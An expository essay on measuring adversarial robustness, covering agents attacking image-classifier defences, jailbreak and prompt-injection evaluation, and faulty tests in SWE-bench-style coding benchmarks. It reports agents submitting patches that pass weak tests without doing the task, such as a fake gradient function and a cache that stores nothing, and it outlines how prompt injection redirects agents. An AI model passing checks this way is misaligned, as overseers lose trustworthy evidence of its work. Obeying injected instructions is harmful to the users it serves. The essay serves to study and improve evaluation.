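The agent attacks in four stages, as a human attacker would. First, it gets the defence to run on a picture and return its output. Second, it rewrites the defence to allow a gradient to be calculated, which shows how to change each pixel to make the classifier's answer worse. Third, it tries a single step in that direction. Finally, it takes many small steps to produce the pictures it submits.

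Carlini and colleagues also graded each step to find where agents got stuck. They acknowledge that these intermediate grades are subjective, because the second step requires a "useful" gradient and there is no objective test for usefulness. In one case, the agent couldn't calculate a real gradient, so it wrote a function that returned the sum of the picture's pixels. This function would have passed a program that checked only whether the gradient existed and was not zero, but it didn't help find an adversarial example. Agents also sometimes failed to recognise that their version of a defence was correct. Some defences use random numbers, so their output varies from run to run, and the agents found a mismatch when they compared two outputs.

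By these grades, Sonnet 3.7 completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. The first three figures are useful for diagnosis, but a different grader might have put them a little higher or lower. The last figure depends only on the submitted images, so a different grader would not change it. Readers can examine the failures more closely in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a public collection of the agents' logs.

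Carlini and colleagues intended the benchmark to test attacks that exploit knowledge of how a defence works inside, but some defences can be broken just by trying many perturbations and keeping whatever lowers the accuracy. Both kinds of attack get the same credit because the final check doesn't take method into account. The researchers expect this problem to shrink as agents improve, because attacks that use knowledge of the defence often do better.

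### What a break leaves open

Human researchers had already broken several of the defences and published their attacks. This creates a risk of contamination, which is a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons not to worry much. Scores were very low, so anything the models had seen in training had not helped them enough to succeed often. And when the researchers gave a model the published attack paper, its success rate did not improve significantly.

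Both reasons depend on the models being weak, so they will stop applying as models improve. The best result on real defences rose from 21% in the preprint to 37% in the conference version, although the 37% combines several agents. A model that can turn an attack paper into working code would benefit from having that paper in its training data. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding new defences as researchers publish them, which should help until those defences also appear in training data.

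The checker's result is still correct even with contamination, because a remembered attack that works does make the defence misclassify the pictures. But contamination makes the score weaker evidence of how well the agent would do against a defence that nobody has attacked before.

A successful attack also shows only that the benchmark's copy of the defence can be broken. Carlini and colleagues had many defences to set up and may have chosen poor settings for some or simplified others. They warn against treating a successful attack as conclusive evidence against the original method. The checker can't detect these differences from the original because it tests only the copy.

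It is just as uncertain how the results carry over to commercial software. Research code is messier and less documented, but it is also much shorter than production code, which can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Carlini and colleagues conclude that research code is neither strictly harder nor strictly easier to attack. That seems right, so a score of 37% can't be adjusted up or down to predict the success rate on a company's product.

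### Is the pixel bound a proxy?

Carlini and colleagues take the pixel bound as given when they claim to be "proxy-free," but the bound is itself a proxy, and it is part of how the benchmark's problem is defined. An altered picture of a frog is interesting only if it still looks like a frog. No program can establish that with certainty, so researchers limit the change to each pixel instead.

How well the bound works depends partly on whether the change must go unnoticed or people only need to see the same object. People can sometimes spot the change at 8/255. In a user study with photographs of faces, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that volunteers identified the altered picture 60.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained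 Detail Targeting* (2026) flagged 27.4% of altered pictures at that bound and 42% at twice that bound. Many benchmarks are built on the assumption that 8/255 is imperceptible, yet *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used it to show survey participants what a "highly perturbed" picture looks like.

Under the same bound, some pictures can also change much more than others. *RAID* (2025) measured the distortion with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where zero means identical. At a bound of 8/255, the average was 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

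An attack that makes a picture of a frog stop looking like a frog is a more serious problem than one that only adds visible speckle, which may not matter. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested a strongly defended classifier on 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and it got 2,629 wrong. The study classed 727 of these as invalid because they no longer recognisably showed the original class. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. Excluding all the invalid pictures raises the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5% (7,371 of 9,273).

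*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* makes a similar complaint. It reports that people at a lecture by Fort, one of the multi-resolution defence's two designers, saw pictures that attackers had altered within the 8/255 bound, together with a short list of classes, and agreed with the class the attacker was aiming for. In one example, a house had become a road. If people see a road, it is odd to count "road" as the classifier's mistake. This evidence is weaker, though, because the note gives no numbers, a short list makes it easier to pick the attacker's class, and the defence's designers have an interest in the result.

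These errors probably make little difference to most of the breaks in AutoAdvExBench. The 727 invalid pictures were about 7% of the full set of 10,000. If a similar share of a defence's 1,000 pictures were invalid, correcting for them could lift a defence with 40% accuracy above a threshold of 43%, but not one with 5%. Most of the real defences broken in the preprint ended below 20%. The errors matter more for strong defences, where an attacker may have to change what the picture shows to succeed.

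The opposite error occurs when a picture changes class but the classifier's answer stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered 100 handwritten digits within a limit on the change while keeping the classifier's answer the same. For 48 of them, at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a different label from the original. A second attack achieved this for only 14. An accuracy count would treat all of the classifier's answers as correct. This error can't produce a false break in AutoAdvExBench, but it means high accuracy under attack isn't always good.

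A better choice of *ε* would not remove the problem. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that one perturbation can leave an object recognisable while another of the same size turns it into something else. Any bound on size allows both or excludes both, so perfect robust accuracy may be neither achievable nor desirable. Researchers could replace the pixel bound with a learned measure of visual similarity, but such measures are also vulnerable to adversarial attack, so an agent could pass by fooling the measure instead of the defence.

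Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, defend the bound on more modest grounds. They call resistance to small pixel changes a "toy" problem and a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, since a classifier that succeeds within the bound may still fail on pictures altered in some other way. The bound gives researchers a fixed problem on which to compare methods. Attacks on language models usually have no such limit, and the goal is often to obtain a "harmful" answer, which takes a judge to recognise. When the judge is another model, a defence could run the same judge internally and block whatever it flags, which would guarantee a perfect score. Some researchers reply that the newer problems are messy because they are real. That may be so, but measurements show that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved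 after a decade of work.

### Why half?

The rule that a defence is broken when its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy is also a convention. A relative threshold makes sense because defences differ in clean accuracy. One defence in the Carlini and colleagues preprint, listed as Trapdoor, classified only 37.7% of images correctly before any attack, so under a fixed threshold of 43% it would have counted as broken without one.

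The threshold of half the clean accuracy is arbitrary, though. The best attack on another defence lowered its accuracy from 85.3% to 48.3%, which doesn't count as a break but would if the threshold were two thirds of the clean accuracy. A company that used the classifier to screen uploaded pictures would still have little reason to trust it at 48.3% accuracy, and someone trying to get a single picture past it may need only one mistake.

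The threshold may also make a perfect score impossible. TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, has a clean accuracy of 85.4% in the benchmark, and the best attack in the preprint reduced that to 57.2%. An attacker would have to get it below 42.7% to break the defense. If no perturbations within the bound can do that, no agent can receive credit for TRADES, and the highest possible score is less than 100%.

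## Why an attack can disprove robustness but not prove it

The best attack by an agent left TRADES with 57.2% accuracy, but this doesn't prove it would resist other attacks equally well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists a TRADES model at 53.08% under a stronger set of attacks. Part of the gap may come from the choice of pictures, but a better attacker might lower the figure further.

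### True robust accuracy

A defender wants to know the share of pictures that the classifier names correctly whatever an attacker does within the bound. This share is the true robust accuracy, *R*. For *n* pictures,

*R* = (number of pictures *i* with *f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*) = *y*ᵢ for every allowed *δ*) / *n*

An attack *A* submits only one alteration for each picture, *a*ᵢ, so it measures

*R*(*A*) = (number of pictures *i* with *f*(*x*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ) / *n*

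If the classifier is right under every allowed alteration of a picture, it is also right under *a*ᵢ. Every picture that counts towards *R* therefore counts towards *R*(*A*), and

*R* ≤ *R*(*A*)

for any attack that keeps to the bound. The two are equal only if the attack finds a mistake on every picture where one exists.

Suppose a classifier names ten pictures correctly before any attack. A weak attack fools it on pictures 1, 2 and 3, which leaves its accuracy at 70%. A stronger attack fools it on pictures 1, 2 and 4 to 9, which leaves 20%. Both counts are correct, but each is only an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy. Together, the attacks lower that bound to 10%, because only picture 10 survived both.

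Nobody can determine whether the model is robust on picture 10 by testing every allowed change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values, and a bound of 8/255 allows each up to 17 whole-number levels, so there are up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible pictures.

So a test that calls a picture robust because an attack failed can commit false acceptances, but not false rejections. The error always favours the defender. Researchers who test their own defence with a weak attack will report a high figure even if they are honest and count correctly. Nor can readers rank two defences from figures of this kind. If one keeps 70% under its designers' attack and another keeps 40% under a different attack, the second may still be the more robust. (AutoAdvExBench avoids the problem by scoring the attacker, who only has to show that a harmful alteration exists.)

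### Defences that looked robust

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. An early group came from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that conference that were claimed, without a formal proof, to resist attackers with full access to the classifier.

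Most strong attacks on images follow the gradient. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, so the attacks in the original papers failed even though adversarial images still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that dealt with this problem, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Four of the seven ended at 0% accuracy.

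Adversarial training held up much better. One version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, consistent with its designers' claims. RobustBench now lists a classifier from the same paper at 44.04%, so years of better attacks have lowered the figure by only about three points. That is good evidence that the true figure isn't close to zero, but it comes from searches that failed to find more errors.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradient. Several follow from simple logic. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with a different one, so if the classifier still gets some pictures right, the attack must be poor. An attacker who can see inside the classifier should also do at least as well as one who can't.

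Researchers then began to treat the five signs as a complete test and to trust any defence that showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't catch every case. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the signs might miss some. Finding none of the signs is a much weaker reason to trust a measurement than finding one is to distrust it.

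By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results from adaptive attacks (attacks designed for the particular defence), whereas almost none had in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. One defence's accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%, and another's fell from 57% to under 5%.

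Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, so breaking all thirteen does not provide an estimate of the failure rate for all defences. But they did not pick the defences for having failed, and they needed no new technical tools to break them. In some cases, the original researchers had stopped their own attack too early. Every team that replied acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

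The original results for the defence that fell from 57% already contained a sign that its robustness was overstated. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a bound of 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and took their results as evidence that the robustness was genuine. At that bound an attacker can set every brightness value to 0.5, which turns every picture into the same grey rectangle. The classifier has to give that rectangle a single class, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

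Another of the thirteen defences did not fit the definition of *R*, which assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture. This defence used random numbers and misclassified an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker who kept submitting the same picture would eventually succeed without changing it. Evaluators have to decide how often such a defence must classify a picture correctly before the picture counts as robust.

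The agents in AutoAdvExBench write a separate attack for each defence and sometimes succeed. So Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated now looks too strong. They drew it because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. No fixed attack program has replaced designing an attack for each defence.

### One standard attack, and its leaderboard

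AutoAttack is a fixed collection of attacks that researchers can run on any classifier. Some use the classifier's internals and others only its outputs. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, a large study with AutoAttack improved on almost all the original evaluations it covered. The main gain was that results became comparable, because defenders no longer chose the attack for their own headline figure. More than 120 models now have results from the same test.

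In April 2026, the highest entry for CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255 had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered pictures. It dates from 2024 and comes from the study that asked people to look at the classifier's mistakes and found some of the pictures unrecognisable. On CIFAR-100, the highest entry had 42.66% accuracy under attack.

RobustBench shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. For most models the two figures are the same or nearly so, but the exceptions affect the ranking. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on CIFAR-10. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered that to 73.10%, which put it second. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. Another CIFAR-10 model dropped from what would have been fifth place to sixteenth when its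 accuracy was corrected from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Because AutoAttack is fixed, defenders can tune a classifier until the attack fails on it, either deliberately or by keeping whatever scores well. The leaderboard's organisers anticipated this and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags its result as a possible overestimate. If a model's accuracy under the strongest known attack equals its AutoAttack accuracy, nobody has submitted a better attack. One may not exist, or researchers may not have tried very hard to find one.

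### Proving a limit from below

Certified methods approach *R* from the other side. They try to prove that no allowed alteration of a picture can change the classifier's answer. The share of pictures for which the proof succeeds is the certified accuracy, *C*, and it can't exceed *R*. Together with an attack, it gives

*C* ≤ *R* ≤ *R*(*A*)

(Papers on certified training often call attacks the lower bound and certificates the upper bound, because they are describing the classifier's error instead of its accuracy.)

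A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the highest-scoring class. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, checks the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the smallest margin over all allowed alterations is above zero, the picture is robust. An exact verifier, called "complete", can determine whether the picture is robust. An incomplete verifier computes a number that is guaranteed to be no larger than the smallest margin. If that number is positive, the picture is certified as robust; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

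The cheapest incomplete method is interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Take a toy network with one input, *x* = 0.5, that may move by 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The score of the correct class is 2*x* and the score of the rival is *x* + 0.3. The ranges are:

2*x*: from 0.8 to 1.2

*x* + 0.3: from 0.7 to 0.9

The method subtracts the rival's highest score from the correct class's lowest and gets 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so it can't certify the picture as robust. But both scores depend on the same *x*, and no value of *x* produces 0.8 and 0.9 together. The actual margin is *x* − 0.3, which is never less than 0.1, so the picture is robust. An incomplete verifier can therefore reject a robust picture but can't accept one that isn't robust, which is the reverse of an attack.

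Exact answers take a lot of computation. Many classifiers are ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If an allowed alteration could switch a unit either way, a verifier can consider the two cases separately, but 50 such units give up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Good verifiers rule out many combinations at once, but not always enough to make the problem manageable. Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP. De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

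This result also helps explain the asymmetry between attack and defence. An altered picture can prove that a harmful alteration exists, and anyone can check it quickly, but there may be no short proof that none exists. If there were a short proof for every case without a harmful alteration, that would imply things most computer scientists think are false.

### How close the two limits come

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both limits for the same models. In its method, a teacher network trained on adversarial examples helps train a student network whose robustness is easier to prove. The table adds two models from RobustBench.

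| Classifier and bound | Unaltered pictures | Under attack (upper limit) | Certified (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| Student, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Student, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Teacher, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| RobustBench model with a certificate, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
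| Highest RobustBench entry, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none listed |

For the student at 8/255, the true robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. On about 85 of the 10,000 pictures, the attack found no mistake, but the verifier did not prove that none exists. The same is true of about 40 pictures for the RobustBench model with a certificate.

The teacher's true robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 41.99%. The zero in its row is weak evidence, because Melis and colleagues tried to certify only ten pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tried 500 on a similar teacher, for up to 600 seconds each, and certified none. Both teachers get more than half of the test pictures wrong under attack, so robustness can't be proved for those. For the others, a missing proof doesn't mean that a harmful alteration exists.

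Making robustness provable reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The student at 8/255 gets nearly half of them wrong, while the highest RobustBench entry gets about 6% wrong. The student's certified accuracy is also lower than the 40.39% that Melis and colleagues list for SortNet, a specialised design that limits how much its output can change when its input changes. De Palma notes that extra generated training pictures help networks of this type, so the best certified accuracy may now be higher, but it is still far below 73.71%.

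Where both limits are available, attacks usually give a figure within a few points of the true robust accuracy, and sometimes within one. When it has run only an incomplete verifier, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what a complete one could certify. Nobody has proved that the leader is more robust than the student, though the small gaps make it plausible that the leaderboard's figures are also roughly right. But developers trained the networks with small gaps to be easy to analyse, and the corrections to MeanSparse show that AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of other networks.

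### Why language models have no such bracket

Everything so far depends on a clear goal (a wrong class), a bound (*ε*) and a metric (accuracy). Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on attacking language models has mostly lost all three. The ICML 2026 version of their paper has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

Their main example is the jailbreak, a text that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the answer for certain phrases, and later ones usually had another language model judge it. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model, so a harmful answer passes as safe. Human judges aren't always reliable either, since someone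 without expert knowledge can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Attacks on image classifiers need a limit on how much they change the image, because a large enough change can change the correct class. Harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input, so attacks that try to elicit it need no such limit and can use any text. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model. But a few attacks are clearly uninteresting, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the attacker supplied, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

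Besides adding noise, an unreliable judge can make the measured figure too low, so it may no longer be an upper limit on robustness. Suppose an attack gets answers to 60 of 100 forbidden requests, and the judge calls all 60 harmful although 25 are useless. The measured safety is 40%, but the model actually withstood this attack on 65 requests. If it would withstand every possible attack on 50 of them, its true robustness is 50%, which is higher than the measured figure. This can't happen with misclassified pictures if the attack stays within the bound.

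Even with a perfect judge, the upper limit that an attack sets on robustness may be well above the true value. For images, automatic attacks found worse cases than people did. For language models, Rando and colleagues reported that skilled people still outperformed automatic methods, so a low success rate for automatic attacks was weak evidence of robustness. Agents have since devised better attack algorithms, which should lower the limit but can't show how far it remains from the true value.

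Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial pictures, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas an image classifier has to keep recognising guacamole while never calling a cat guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can appear in many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Others say that newer models are harder to attack. That may be true of typical attacks, but *R* depends on the worst one.

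### What a direct check would need

In prompt injection, at least the attack's goal can be made precise. The attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. If the forbidden action is sending an e-mail to a particular address, a program can check whether the agent sent it, so no judge has to decide whether the e-mail was harmful. But there is still no bound on what the attacker can write.

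Rando and colleagues mention two possible bounds for language models: a prefix of fixed length, or limited changes to a sentence. If researchers also defined the forbidden outcome precisely, they could define a counterpart to *R*, the share of tasks on which no allowed text produces that outcome. Any attack would again give an upper limit on this share. If the set of allowed texts were very small, a computer could find the exact value by testing them all. For example, a list of 10,000 words gives 100 million two-word prefixes, which is a large but feasible number of runs. The same list gives 10⁴⁰ ten-word prefixes, which is too many to test, so researchers would need a proof instead.

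The model also has to stay the same, including any random choices it makes, or a second laboratory can't reproduce the result. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so the test has to use a frozen copy. The test also needs a separate measure of usefulness, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. For an image classifier, that measure is accuracy on unaltered pictures, but a general-purpose model has no single equivalent. A test could use a fixed set of ordinary tasks, but it would then measure usefulness only on those tasks.

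A check like this would be a toy problem, like the pixel bound, and real attackers wouldn't keep to ten words. Rando and colleagues accept that limitation but think research meant to build understanding should start with problems precise enough to measure. They think loosely defined attacks are still worth demonstrating when the danger is immediate. The work on images is a reason to keep expectations modest, since a precise definition made the early failures easy to expose but didn't make robust classifiers easy to build.

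## Program tests as checkers

A program test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Like an attack on a classifier, it can miss mistakes, so code that passes may still be wrong. It can also reject working code, which an attack cannot do, by checking for something that wasn't in the task description. Audits of SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it have found many errors of both kinds.

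### How SWE-bench grades a change

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers may merge into the code. The researchers kept merged requests that fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Each of these supplies the old code, the text of the issue, a reference solution (the fix that the maintainers merged) and tests.

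The researchers ran the tests before and after applying each fix. Tests that failed before and passed after, called fail-to-pass tests, show whether a change solves the problem. Tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, show whether a change has broken something else. The researchers dropped every task that had no fail-to-pass test. About 93,000 pull requests yielded 2,294 tasks.

An agent receives the old code and the issue but not the tests. It returns a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The checker restores the old code, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The agent gets credit only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test that doesn't run counts as a failure. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so whether the agent is judged to have fixed the issue often depends on a single test.

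The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to confirm that their own fix worked and would keep working, not to grade other people's code. Before including a task, Jimenez and colleagues checked that the reference solution passes the tests and the old code fails them, but they didn't try any other solutions, right or wrong.

### Where the tests and the task can disagree

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe an ideal task with three nested sets of behaviour:

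*T* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *G*

*T* is the set of behaviours the tests check, *P* is the set the task requires, and *G* is the set the reference solution shows. Suppose an issue asks for a clear error message when a file is missing. The reference solution prints "File not found" in red, and the tests check only that the program doesn't crash. Not crashing is in all three sets. The clear message is in *P* and *G* but not in *T*. The red text, which was the programmer's choice, is only in *G*.

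False acceptances come from the gap between *T* and *P*. A program that prints nothing and exits would pass these tests, though it doesn't do what the issue requires. False rejections occur when the tests check something outside *P*. A test for the exact words "File not found" would reject a program that printed "No such file".

Running the reference solution can't reveal either error, because it confirms only that *T* lies within *G*, and *G* also includes the exact wording of the message.

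### Tests that are too strict

Overly strict tests were the first problem to get attention. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, three per task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, the issue described a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that ignored one of its settings. The test required a warning with specific wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see.

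OpenAI discarded any task that at least one of its three reviewers considered seriously flawed, and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. The best available score for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on this subset. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

The screening missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required one way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features that the task description left out. The other 5.1% had various faults.

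One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show the type labels that programmers attach to variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that does not appear in the issue. An agent that does the same job with a differently named function fails before any test runs. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude such tasks by discarding those whose tests caused import errors on the old code, but neither that filter nor the three reviewers caught this one.

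A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has tests that check more than the task description asks for. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only the third, about a missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and unfair tests are one possible cause of that trouble. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. That is probably a minimum, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

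A false rejection is also harder to prove than a false acceptance. One failing input can show that a passing patch is wrong, but when a patch fails, someone has to decide whether the test was fair. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to make that decision for whole benchmarks. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that people had already labelled, they flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

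Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed. In one of the flagged tasks, a web form crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The issue is only about stopping the crash, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0".

That 61% is an upper limit on the share of patches that were correct, because a looser test also lets bad patches pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Most of those they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Even so, unfair tests probably account for a good part of the difference between the two groups.

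### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and include written requirements as well as the issue. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

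The estimate combines two counts. Agents supervised by a researcher examined 286 tasks that a filter had flagged as suspicious and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two groups disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests make a task too easy to pass, so "broken" includes tasks that are too easy as well as tasks that are too hard.

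Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went through the same 731 tasks and repaired or discarded 480 of them.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
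| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

This doesn't mean that two thirds of the old verdicts were wrong. About half of the 480 tasks had faults in the grading software or environment, and some of those faults may never have changed a result, but others did. In one task, a correct solution had to edit a file that the hidden tests also changed, so the checker couldn't install its tests. This kind of clash caused 44 failed runs by two models.

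The engineers usually repaired a strict test by adding the missing requirement to the instructions and leaving the test unchanged. One task asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No agent had solved this task. After the engineers added a clause about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems that tried it succeeded.

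A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, checked each repair by writing a solution from the new instructions. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed. This is close to Bercovich's test with two experts, except that the second expert writes a solution instead of a checker. A pass is good evidence that the instructions are sufficient, but not that every valid solution would pass.

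The systems that Dan and colleagues tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. The repairs did less to address weak tests. In one discarded task, an agent could pass with a cache (a store of recent results) that never stored anything. The engineers removed the tasks with weak tests that they noticed instead of writing new tests for them. Any they overlooked are still in the benchmark, so some of the passes counted in the 99.4% score may be false acceptances.

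### Tests that are too weak

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took three agents' passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and ran the rest of each project's existing tests on them. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

A full set of tests can still miss mistakes. In one sympy issue, creating a point sometimes caused an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. An agent's patch removed the error by disabling the check in that situation, so the program would now accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

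Wang and colleagues had a language model look for mistakes like this by writing tests on which a patch and the reference solution behave differently. It found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and found 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because a patch may differ from the reference solution in ways the issue leaves open. In terms of the nested sets, the tests covered all of *G*, only some of which is also in *P*.

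Yao and colleagues designed TestJack to avoid this problem. For each passing attempt, or trial, a language model breaks the task description into separate requirements, compares them with the agent's patch and writes tests for suspected faults. A test becomes a witness against the patch if it meets three conditions:

1. It checks something that the task requires.
2. The reference solution passes it.
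3. The agent's patch fails it.

The first condition keeps the test within *P*, and the second guards against a mistaken test. A computer can check the second and third conditions by running the test. To check the first, another model compares the test with the task description and rejects the test if the description doesn't require the behaviour being tested.

TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing trials, or 34.4%. Counting those as failures lowers the pass rate across all 8,862 trials from 50.6% to 33.2%.

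| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

Some of the refuted patches were incomplete. A SWE-Bench Pro task for Navidrome, a music server, required a new database column to hold the locations of album pictures. The agent wrote code that used the column but never created it. The benchmark ran one test, which checked only that the program detected a picture in a folder. Other tests already in the project failed with a message that the column did not exist.

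Another task, from the Open Library website, asked for a count of the notes that a program couldn't move because of a conflict. The test contained one conflict. The agent's code returned 1 whenever there was any conflict, so it passed. The code also abandoned the whole operation instead of moving the notes that had no conflict. Yao and colleagues don't conclude that the agent was cheating, because someone could read parts of the task description as permitting this.

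### How far to trust the refutations

The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which accounts for 80% of the refutations. The rate for the other four benchmarks together is 18.6%. The highest rate, 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, comes from 28 trials on only two tasks.

The low rate on SWE-bench Verified could mean that its tests are better, but it could also reflect the tasks, which usually need smaller changes and so leave less room for mistakes. Memorization could lower the rate too. If an agent reproduces the reference solution from its training data, no witness test can refute its patch, because a witness test has to pass on that solution.

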